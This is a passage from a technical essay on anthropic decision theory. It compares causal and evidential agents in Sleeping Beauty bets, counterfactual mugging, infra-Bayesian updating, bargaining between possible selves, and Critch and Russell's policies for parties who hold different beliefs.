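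2(*n* + 1)/(3*n* + 4),

which is 1/2 if there is nobody else, about 0.65 with ten others, and close to 2/3 with a large population. So the price of a bet on a coin depends on how many bystanders the agent cares about. As Armstrong notes, halfers face a similar problem when they have to decide which observers to count.

Armstrong extends the theory to agents that aren't identical by letting them rely on any assumption about their joint decision that comes true if they all believe it. Suppose each copy has an even chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value the ticket five pence more. If the price is below 2/3 of a pound, or above 2/3 of a pound plus five pence, the copies can assume that they will decide alike. At prices in between they can't, because if they acted on that assumption, one might buy and the other refuse.

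Matolcsi's choice between a chocolate on heads and a chocolate with probability *p* gives further prices. Beauty was indifferent at 1/3 if a second, forgotten chocolate was as good as the first, and at about 0.382 if it added nothing. Suppose instead that it is worth a fraction *v* of the first. With random chocolates on tails, she gets exactly one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and two with probability *p*², so she is indifferent when

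½*p* + ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 + *v*)*p*²] = ½,

or 3*p* − (1 − *v*)*p*² = 1. With *v* = 1 this gives 1/3. With *v* = ½ it gives about 0.354, and with *v* = 0 it gives (3 − √5)/2, which is the 0.382.

That last figure also depends on drawing a fresh random number at each waking. If a single draw settled both wakings, someone who sees no value in repetition would get her chocolate on tails with probability *p*, and would be indifferent at *p* = ½. The number of draws is not evidence about how the coin landed, so it is hard to regard 0.382 as her degree of belief in heads, although it correctly describes how she should choose.

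### Counting the copies twice

An agent that adds up its copies' gains can also go wrong by using a self-locating probability on top of the sum. Suppose that Beauty is a thirder and an evidential agent. She gives tails a probability of 2/3. She also reasons that if she buys the ticket now, she buys it at her other waking too, so she credits her choice with both gains on tails. Buying is then worth

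⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* = 4/3 − (5/3)*x*,

and she will pay up to 4/5. At a price of 75 pence she buys, although by Sunday's reckoning the policy loses 12.5 pence on average. The second waking has entered the calculation twice, once by making tails more probable and once by doubling the gain.

| Highest price for the ticket | Causal: counts only the ticket she is buying now | Evidential: counts both tickets on tails |
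|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |

An evidential halfer and a causal thirder pay the same. As Armstrong says of such cases, one can't tell from Beauty's actions how she assigns probabilities or which decision theory she follows.

The four kinds of agent also value paying Omega differently if it runs its simulation before the toss. Suppose the prize is *R* and all the copies care only about the real person's money. The causal thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being each of the three minds that might be hearing the request, so she values paying at ⅓*R* − ⅓ × 100. The causal halfer assigns 1/2 to being the simulation on heads and 1/4 to being each of the two minds on tails. The evidential agents count the real person's loss in full whenever the coin lands tails.

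| | Value of paying | Prize of $101 | Prize of $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | ½*R* − 50 | +$0.50 | −$20 |
| Causal thirder | ⅓*R* − 33.33 | +$0.33 | −$13.33 |
| Evidential halfer | ½*R* − 50 | +$0.50 | −$20 |
| Causal halfer | ½*R* − 25 | +$25.50 | +$5 |
| Evidential thirder | ⅓*R* − 66.67 | −$33 | −$46.67 |

With Nesov's prize of $10,000, all of them pay. With smaller prizes, the causal halfer pays when paying was a bad policy, and the evidential thirder turns down Wei Dai's deal with a $101 prize, which was worth accepting before the toss.

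The philosopher R. A. Briggs devised a pair of bets that someone can use to exploit the evidential thirder. Beauty can take one on Sunday and the other each time she wakes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet at each waking | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, the first bet is worth $1.50 on average. When she wakes, she values the second bet at ⅔ × 12 − ⅓ × 19, or about $1.67, so she takes it too and loses $2 in total whichever way the coin landed. A causal thirder would count only one gain of $6 and decline the second bet.

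### Should such an agent change its beliefs?

DiGiovanni defends the evidential thirder in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, he says, she will commit to taking only the first bet, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't, she has to decide when she wakes. By then she thinks that tails is likely and that her choice is correlated with her other self's. Both seem to her relevant to how good the bet is, and he sees no principled reason to ignore either. On his view, the combined loss from the two bets matters only from Sunday's perspective, which she no longer occupies.

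His critics want betting odds to match the strength of one's evidence. DiGiovanni quotes an example from Paul Christiano. A calculator that is right 99 percent of the time reports that a mathematical claim is true, and you had thought the claim as likely to be true as false. Suppose there are 10,000 copies of you, each with its own calculator, and you care equally about all their winnings. If the claim is true, about 9,900 of them see "true", and if it is false, about 100 do. Your evidence therefore favours the claim by 99 to one. If you then also count the winnings of 9,900 copies against the losses of 100, you multiply by 99 again and bet at odds of 9,801 to one. Christiano thinks it is clear that you should bet at 99 to one.

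DiGiovanni could accept that those odds are surprising and still say that your confidence is 99 percent, since odds also reflect how much you think depends on your choice. He thinks it would be stranger to adjust your beliefs to avoid those odds. Beauty would then have to be a halfer to the extent that she accepted evidential decision theory and a thirder to the extent that she accepted causal decision theory. Her belief about how the coin landed would also depend on whether she cared about her other wakings. Beliefs shouldn't depend on such things, but this doesn't settle what she should do.

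Being a halfer doesn't always help an evidential agent either. DiGiovanni describes ten people in cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one of them gets a red jacket at random, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket can accept a deal that brings, say, $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Suppose you have a red jacket, care only about your own money, and refuse to update on the jacket because somebody was bound to get one. You value the deal at ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2 and accept. But before the jackets were handed out, the expected value of a policy of accepting was ½ × 1/10 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25. Someone who updates on the jacket thinks tails is ten times as likely as heads, and declines.

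Vincent Conitzer showed that halfers can double count too, when the wakings differ in some irrelevant detail. Suppose that on tails Beauty wakes once in a red room and once in a blue one, and on heads she wakes once, in a room of random colour. If a halfer only rules out possibilities that don't fit what she sees, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she sees red. If she also assumes that she would choose the same way in a blue room, she counts both gains and pays up to 4/5 for the ticket.

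### When the best policy and the causal choice agree

The causal thirder's success with the ticket generalises. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that causal thirders maximise their expected total payout in every *additive* game. In such a game, Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she learns, and each action adds a fixed amount to the total whatever she does at her other wakings. Causal halfers sometimes fail to maximise their expected total. For example, they turn down the ticket at 60 pence, although buying it would gain them 10 pence on average.

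Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* covers games that aren't additive. UDT is updateless decision theory, CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is the self-indication assumption, the thirders' rule. The agent moves through a series of states and remembers nothing, so it chooses, possibly at random, based only on its current observation. The expected number of steps must be finite, and a single utility function must score the final state, so all the copies want the same thing. Any predictor must work by running a copy of the agent. Under these conditions, a CDT agent that uses SIA and expects to follow the best policy everywhere else has no reason to depart from it now.

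To see why, suppose the agent shifts a small probability ε from action *a* to action *b* whenever it makes a certain observation. Its expected utility at the start changes by approximately

ε × Σ *N*(*s*) × [*Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The sum covers the states where the agent makes that observation. *N*(*s*) is the expected number of times it will be in state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected utility of doing *a* there once and otherwise following the policy. A thirder's probability of being in *s* is proportional to *N*(*s*), so the sum is positive exactly when a causal thirder would prefer to do *b*. If the policy is the best available, no such shift can improve it.

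The converse doesn't hold. Suppose that on heads Omega runs two simulations and awards the prize only if both pay. A causal thirder who expects the others to refuse will refuse too, because paying alone can't win the prize. If she expects them to pay, she will pay. Both policies are therefore stable, but the policy of paying is worth $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, and her probabilities don't determine which she should adopt.

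The agent must also be able to randomise. In a game of Conitzer's, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she expects to press the same button at both other wakings, whichever it is, pressing Right now gets her $100 more. So a causal agent that can't randomise presses Right every time and gets $100, though always pressing Left would have got her $200. If she can randomise, the best policy is to press Right about 15 percent of the time, which gets her about $221 on average. A causal agent who expects to follow that policy has no reason to change. Nobody disputes the probabilities in this game, so doing badly in a game doesn't show that one's probabilities are wrong.

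Caspar Oesterheld gave a counterpart for evidential agents in the comments on Taylor's post. The agent rules out only those histories in which nobody makes its observation, and divides the probability of each remaining history equally among the copies in it who do. It then assumes that all those copies act as it does. The division and the assumption cancel out, so the best policy again passes the test. This result holds only if the chance that someone makes the observation doesn't depend on how the agent would respond to it. The method also leaves out links between copies that see different things, which caused the problem with the coloured rooms. When a commenter suggested that dividing the probabilities and adding them together again achieved nothing, Oesterheld agreed that it had no mathematical purpose and served only to give the evidential agent self-locating beliefs.

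*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats evidential decision theory with double halving, and causal decision theory with thirding, as alternatives to finding the policy that is best as judged in advance.

### Predictors that don't simulate

These results don't cover an Omega that predicts without running a copy. Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent could reason as if there were copies anyway. In one example, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice and forgets the first time. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora doesn't simulate anyone, but the formula is the same as if, at each decision, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability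 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Two decisions would make six simulations, so Dorothea can assign probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and reason causally from there.

Exact models of this kind exist only when the dependence is a suitable polynomial. If it is only continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it. If it is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can assign self-locating probabilities without any simulations, so that the policy that is best in advance is always one a causal agent could follow. Their methods also assume that separate decisions are independent once the policies are fixed. They show that in some discontinuous cases, no reasonable self-locating beliefs would allow a causal agent to follow the best policy. If Omega rewarded only agents certain to pay, for example, the dependence would be discontinuous, since someone who would pay 99.9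 percent of the time would get nothing.

One suggestion is that an agent might identify with anything sure to act as she does, even a prediction in Omega's mind. This is hard to accept if she knows that Omega made the prediction from a table of statistics. She has experiences and a table doesn't, so she seems to have excellent evidence that she isn't in it. She could still use the probability of being the prediction as a device for calculating which policy is best, but she would then need some other reason to follow that policy.

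## Can a change of probabilities be combined with a change of utilities?

An agent that is sure it isn't Omega's simulation can still have a reason to pay, either because it keeps its prior probabilities or because it cares about what happens in the world where the coin lands heads. It can also combine the two, for instance by keeping its prior probabilities for some of its aims and updating them for the rest.

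### Updating only about oneself

Wei Dai suggested in the comments on *SUDT* that a utility function might have two parts. The part about other people would keep its prior weights whatever the agent observed, while the weights in the part about the agent itself would change with what it observed. After seeing tails, the agent would then no longer want money for the version of itself that saw heads. This resembles what Christiano reports about his own altruistic and selfish concerns.

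Suppose that Omega splits the prize. On heads, *C* dollars go to a charity and the rest of the $10,000 goes to the agent, while the $100 on tails still comes out of the agent's own pocket. Let *g* be the value of a dollar for the charity, measured in dollars for the agent. After tails,

U(pay) = −100 + *g* × [*P*(heads)/*P*(tails)] × *C*

The agent's own share of the prize doesn't appear, because the agent would have received it on heads. The charity's share is weighted by the prior odds, which here take the place of λ. For a fair coin the odds are 1, so if *g* is 0.05, the agent pays when the charity would get more than $2,000.

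| Charity's share | Agent's share | Value of paying before the toss | After tails, with a two-part utility function | After tails, updating about everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 | −$100 |
| $1,000 | $9,000 | +$4,475 | −$50 | −$100 |
| $4,000 | $6,000 | +$3,050 | +$100 | −$100 |
| $10,000 | $0 | +$200 | +$400 | −$100 |

Moving money from the agent to the charity makes the deal worse before the toss and better after it. The agent then refuses the deal that was worth $4,950 and accepts the one that was worth $200.

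Dai didn't say how to weigh the two parts against each other, and the obvious way makes the agent more selfish after every surprise. If the selfish part counts tails as certain while the altruistic part still gives tails its prior weight of one half, seeing tails halves the agent's concern for real people relative to its concern for itself. An observation that had one chance in a thousand would cut that concern to a thousandth. Using the odds avoids this, because good done on tails then counts in full and good done on heads counts in proportion.

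Even with the right weights, someone can exploit the gap between the two parts. Suppose that on tails Omega asks only for the word "yes". If it predicts a "yes", then on heads it takes $10,000 from the agent and gives the charity $1. Saying "yes" costs nothing on tails. The agent values the charity's dollar on heads at five cents and gives no weight to its own loss there, so it says "yes". Evaluated before the toss, that policy costs the agent about $5,000 on average. An updateless agent would say "no", and an agent that updated about everything would have no reason to say "yes".

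An agent that expected such offers would want to rewrite itself, as Dai's narrowing agents did. Anyone who thinks an earlier self has no authority over a later one can accept this result. But a two-part agent can't defend its altruistic payments by saying they carry out its earlier self's wishes, because it ignores those wishes when the money is its own.

### Keeping a record of what one has ruled out

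An agent could also update on everything but remember how much the excluded branches were worth. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which agents do this. The podcast AXRP (2021) presents it as a response to two difficulties: the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses an agent can consider, and the agent's environment may be able to simulate what the agent will do and treat it better or worse as a result.

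In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of environments without probabilities. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility, as if an opponent called Murphy saw the policy and then picked the worst environment for it. Diffractor and Vanessa use a small game in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* to show why ordinary updating fails here.

Someone tosses a fair coin, and you look at it and say "heads" or "tails". You are in one of two environments, but you don't know which. In COPY, you get 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, you get 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever you say. If it lands heads, you get 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so you only have to decide what to say when it lands heads.

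| What you plan to say on heads | Expected utility in COPY | Expected utility in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" on heads too. When the coin lands heads, the two answers look equally good if you ignore the tails branch, because each gets you 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But the tails branch already contributes 0.5 in COPY and only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts back gives the figures in the table, so you say "tails" as planned.

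An updated belief therefore has to contain both a measure, which gives the remaining possibilities their old weights, and a constant *b*, the expected utility from the branches now excluded. Kosoy and Appel then rescale the result, which doesn't affect the choice. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in 1993.

The constant depends on what you would have done in the excluded branch. If you had foolishly planned to say "heads" on tails, the constant would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Your best answer on heads would then change to "heads".

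In everyday decisions with a single set of probabilities, *b* adds the same amount to every option and so makes no difference. Omega's prediction changes that. After tails, an agent that pays can record the prize that its policy would have won on heads, so paying scores

−0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

An agent that refuses has nothing to record and scores zero.

This version simplifies the theory by letting the constant depend on what the agent does now. Diffractor and Vanessa describe a "Nirvana trick" that gets the same answer with a fixed constant for each environment. Each environment contains a fixed prediction of the agent's policy, and an agent that contradicts the prediction goes to Nirvana, where its reward is infinite. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids any environment whose prediction the agent would contradict. The scores after tails in the mugging are as follows.

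| | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant from heads | 5,000 | 0 | |
| Pay | 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 | Nirvana | 4,950 |
| Refuse | Nirvana | 0 | 0 |

The trick relies on the agent having some chance to show that a mistaken prediction is wrong. The agent in the mugging has that chance because the coin may land tails. But if the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker never rescues anyone he expects to refuse to pay, a traveller he has misjudged dies in the desert and can't show that she would have paid. For such cases, the theory needs a direct description of what each policy leads to.

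Keeping a constant also repairs Fallenstein's pseudo-Bayesian rule, under which the agent pressed the button in 2100 because worlds without a button were given a value of zero. Those worlds contribute 5 if the agent's policy is to press and 495 if it isn't. Adding these to the earlier scores of 494.5 and 5 gives 499.5 and 500, so the agent doesn't press. Raising or lowering all the utilities by the same amount also no longer affects the decision, because the constant changes with them.

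To work out *b*, the agent must know how likely heads was, what Omega would have done on heads in response to each policy, and how much the agent would have valued the result. It can forget everything else about the heads branch, including what it would have spent the money on. But an updateless agent uses these same facts, so the constant doesn't help an agent that can't say how likely a green sky was. If the agent keeps the constant and also gives some probability to being Omega's simulation on heads, it counts the prize twice, the same mistake that led Beauty to overpay for her ticket.

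The constant also doesn't explain why an agent should count $5,000 that it will never receive. In a post about the theory on the AI Alignment Forum, adamShimi lists as one of its merits that updating doesn't discard useful information. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can agree that an agent should keep useful information but deny that the value of the heads branch is still useful once the coin has landed tails. In her view, the game with two environments shows at most that an agent that plans for the worst case can't stay dynamically consistent without the constant, and she has already rejected the demand for consistency.

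The constant the agent records also depends on its values. An agent with Dai's two-part utility function would record only what the charity would have gained. If the charity's share is $4,000, the constant is 0.5 × 0.05 × 4,000 = 100, and paying scores −50 + 100 = 50. This is half the figure in the first table because the weights here still include the coin's probability of one half, but the agent makes the same choice.

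### What could the two selves agree on?

A selfish agent that has fully updated might still pay if its two possible selves could make a deal. In a similar proposal, a commenter on Fallenstein's post about l-zombies wrote that if what you want depends on whether you physically exist, the two copies of you in the mugging have conflicting values and can settle the conflict by bargaining, as any two people would.

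In Nesov's case the two selves have nothing to bargain over, because only the self on heads gains if the agent pays. Two ordinary people could solve this, because the one who gained $10,000 could give the other $200. But no money can pass from heads to tails, so the self on tails does better without a deal.

The standard bargaining solution, due to John Nash, is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, chosen from the deals that leave neither side worse off than no deal. Here the only such deal is to refuse to pay. Demski's toy bargain, in which the agent paid Omega twice and then stopped, gave a different answer because it multiplied the selves' total wealth instead of their gains. This assumes that each self would lose everything she had if they reached no deal, and nothing in the mugging makes that true.

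The two selves can bargain if each can both pay and benefit from the other's willingness to pay. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, for example, both gain $9,900 if they agree to pay and keep the agreement. But neither can enforce it, and each still does better by refusing unless their choices are linked or they care about each other. So bargaining can settle the terms, but the selves need some other reason to comply.

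The two selves could also agree before the toss, but it matters who negotiates. A lawyer hired to represent the self on tails would turn the deal down for the same reason her client would. Only someone who might end up on heads would want the deal, and how much she wants it depends on how likely she thinks heads is, so an agreement made from her position uses the prior again.

The same problem arises between agents that want different things. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant asked whether an agent that goes back to its earlier probabilities should also go back to its earlier values. If it goes back so far that it doesn't know who it is, how could it know what it cares about? The participant illustrated the consequences with two possible worlds, one where lollipops are easy to make and one where paperclips are. One agent wants only lollipops, and another wants only paperclips.

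Suppose that each agent's resources can produce ten of the easy item or one of the hard one, and that the two worlds are equally likely. If each works alone, it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 of the item it wants. If both agree to give all their resources to whichever of them has the easier task, each expects ½ × 20 = 10. Then they find out they are in the world where lollipops are easy. The lollipop agent says it would have handed over everything in the other world, and asks the paperclip agent to do the same now. The paperclip agent would lose one paperclip and gain nothing by agreeing, like an agent that has just seen tails.

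Here an agent that didn't yet know which of the two it would become would choose the trade, since it could expect 10 of whatever it came to want instead of 5.5. That calculation counts a lollipop for one agent as equal to a paperclip for the other, but as the participant acknowledged, there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents. Another participant worried that an agent that accepts every such deal could give away all its resources for the sake of a world in which one and one make three.

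### When the parties disagree about the odds

So far, the parties have agreed on the probabilities before the toss. The AI researcher Andrew Critch asked what a joint policy should look like when they don't. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives a rule for two players who build a machine to act for both of them, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a cake. Both papers look for *Pareto-optimal* policies, which can't be made better for one party without being made worse for another.

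Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. But Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. They must choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

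A robot can't follow the better policy by averaging Alice's and Bob's beliefs and separately averaging their utilities. The average belief is that red and green are equally likely. The average utility is 15 if one person gets the whole cake and 20 if they share it, so this robot always shares. Changing the weights on the two utilities doesn't help, because the colour makes no difference to how much either person enjoys the cake. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights give both Alice and Bob 27.

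The weights have to change with what the robot sees. The robot should start with a weight for each party and multiply it by the probability that party gave to what the robot observed. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, sharing it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. When the parties have the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays fixed. The economist John Harsanyi had already shown that fixed weights are right in that case.

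The policy works as a bet, which Bob loses when a red cake appears. He would then prefer half the cake, but the robot gives it all to Alice. Critch and Russell note that such explicit bets could make contracts more attractive only if the parties remain willing to honour the contracts after the bets are settled. Someone who refuses to pay Omega is unwilling to do this.

The selves on heads and tails can be treated as two such parties, each certain of the result she saw. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some choice of weights, it would be best for a single agent that treated the weights as the probabilities of each party's view being right. If the self on heads has weight *w*, paying scores

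10,000*w* − 100(1 − *w*)

This is positive when *w* is above 1/101. With equal weights it is $4,950, the same as the expected value of paying, calculated before the toss. An updateless agent's prior could therefore equally well describe how much weight each self gets. But refusing is also Pareto-optimal, since paying makes the self on tails worse off, so efficiency alone doesn't favor paying. The two selves would first have to agree on the weights, and the self on tails has no reason to accept a *w* above 1/101.

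Shifting the weights after the toss would give the wrong result here. The self on heads gave tails a probability of zero, so if the coin landed tails, she would lose all her influence and the agent would refuse to pay, even if the selves had agreed to pay. The rule for shifting weights assumes that what happens after one observation doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another, and Omega's prediction violates that assumption. The selves have to compare complete policies instead.

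### Averaging probability and utility together

Abram Demski has suggested an easier way to merge two agents. He would describe each agent by Nesov's measures *P* and *Q*, where *Q* is probability multiplied by utility, then average the two *P*'s and, separately, the two *Q*'s. He believes this works but says he hasn't worked out the details.

It does work for the cake. For simplicity, suppose Alice and Bob agree on how likely the robot is to choose each division, so those probabilities cancel out. When the cake is red, the average *P* is ½ × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5.

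| Division of a red cake | Alice's *Q* | Bob's *Q* | Average *Q* | Average *Q* divided by average *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 27 | 0 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Half each | 18 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

The merged robot gives a red cake to Alice and, by the same calculation, a green one to Bob. This works because the robot multiplies each person's beliefs by only that person's utilities before averaging. Averaging beliefs and utilities separately and then multiplying the averages would also multiply Alice's beliefs by Bob's utilities, and those extra terms make the result wrong.

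The merged robot's utility function assigns 27 to giving Alice the whole cake if the cake is red and 3 if it is green, although neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour. The robot also considers the two colours equally likely, which neither of them believes. The merge has turned their disagreement about probability into a utility function that depends on the state of the world, in this case the cake's colour.

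Demski's method has a drawback that he doesn't discuss. Several pairs of measures can describe the same person's preferences, and the merged robot's choice depends on which pair we use. Suppose we describe Alice by *P* + 0.2*Q* instead of *P* and leave her *Q* unchanged. Her ranking of the divisions stays the same, but the average *P* is now 3.2 if she gets the whole red cake, 2.3 if she and Bob share it, and 0.5 if he gets it all. The three divisions score about 4.2, 4.3 and 3, so the robot cuts the cake in half. (The new *P* adds up to more than one, but scaling Alice's measures down to correct this wouldn't get her any more cake.) Before Alice and Bob can merge their measures, they have to decide which part of each person's preferences to call belief, and they can't work that out from their preferences alone.
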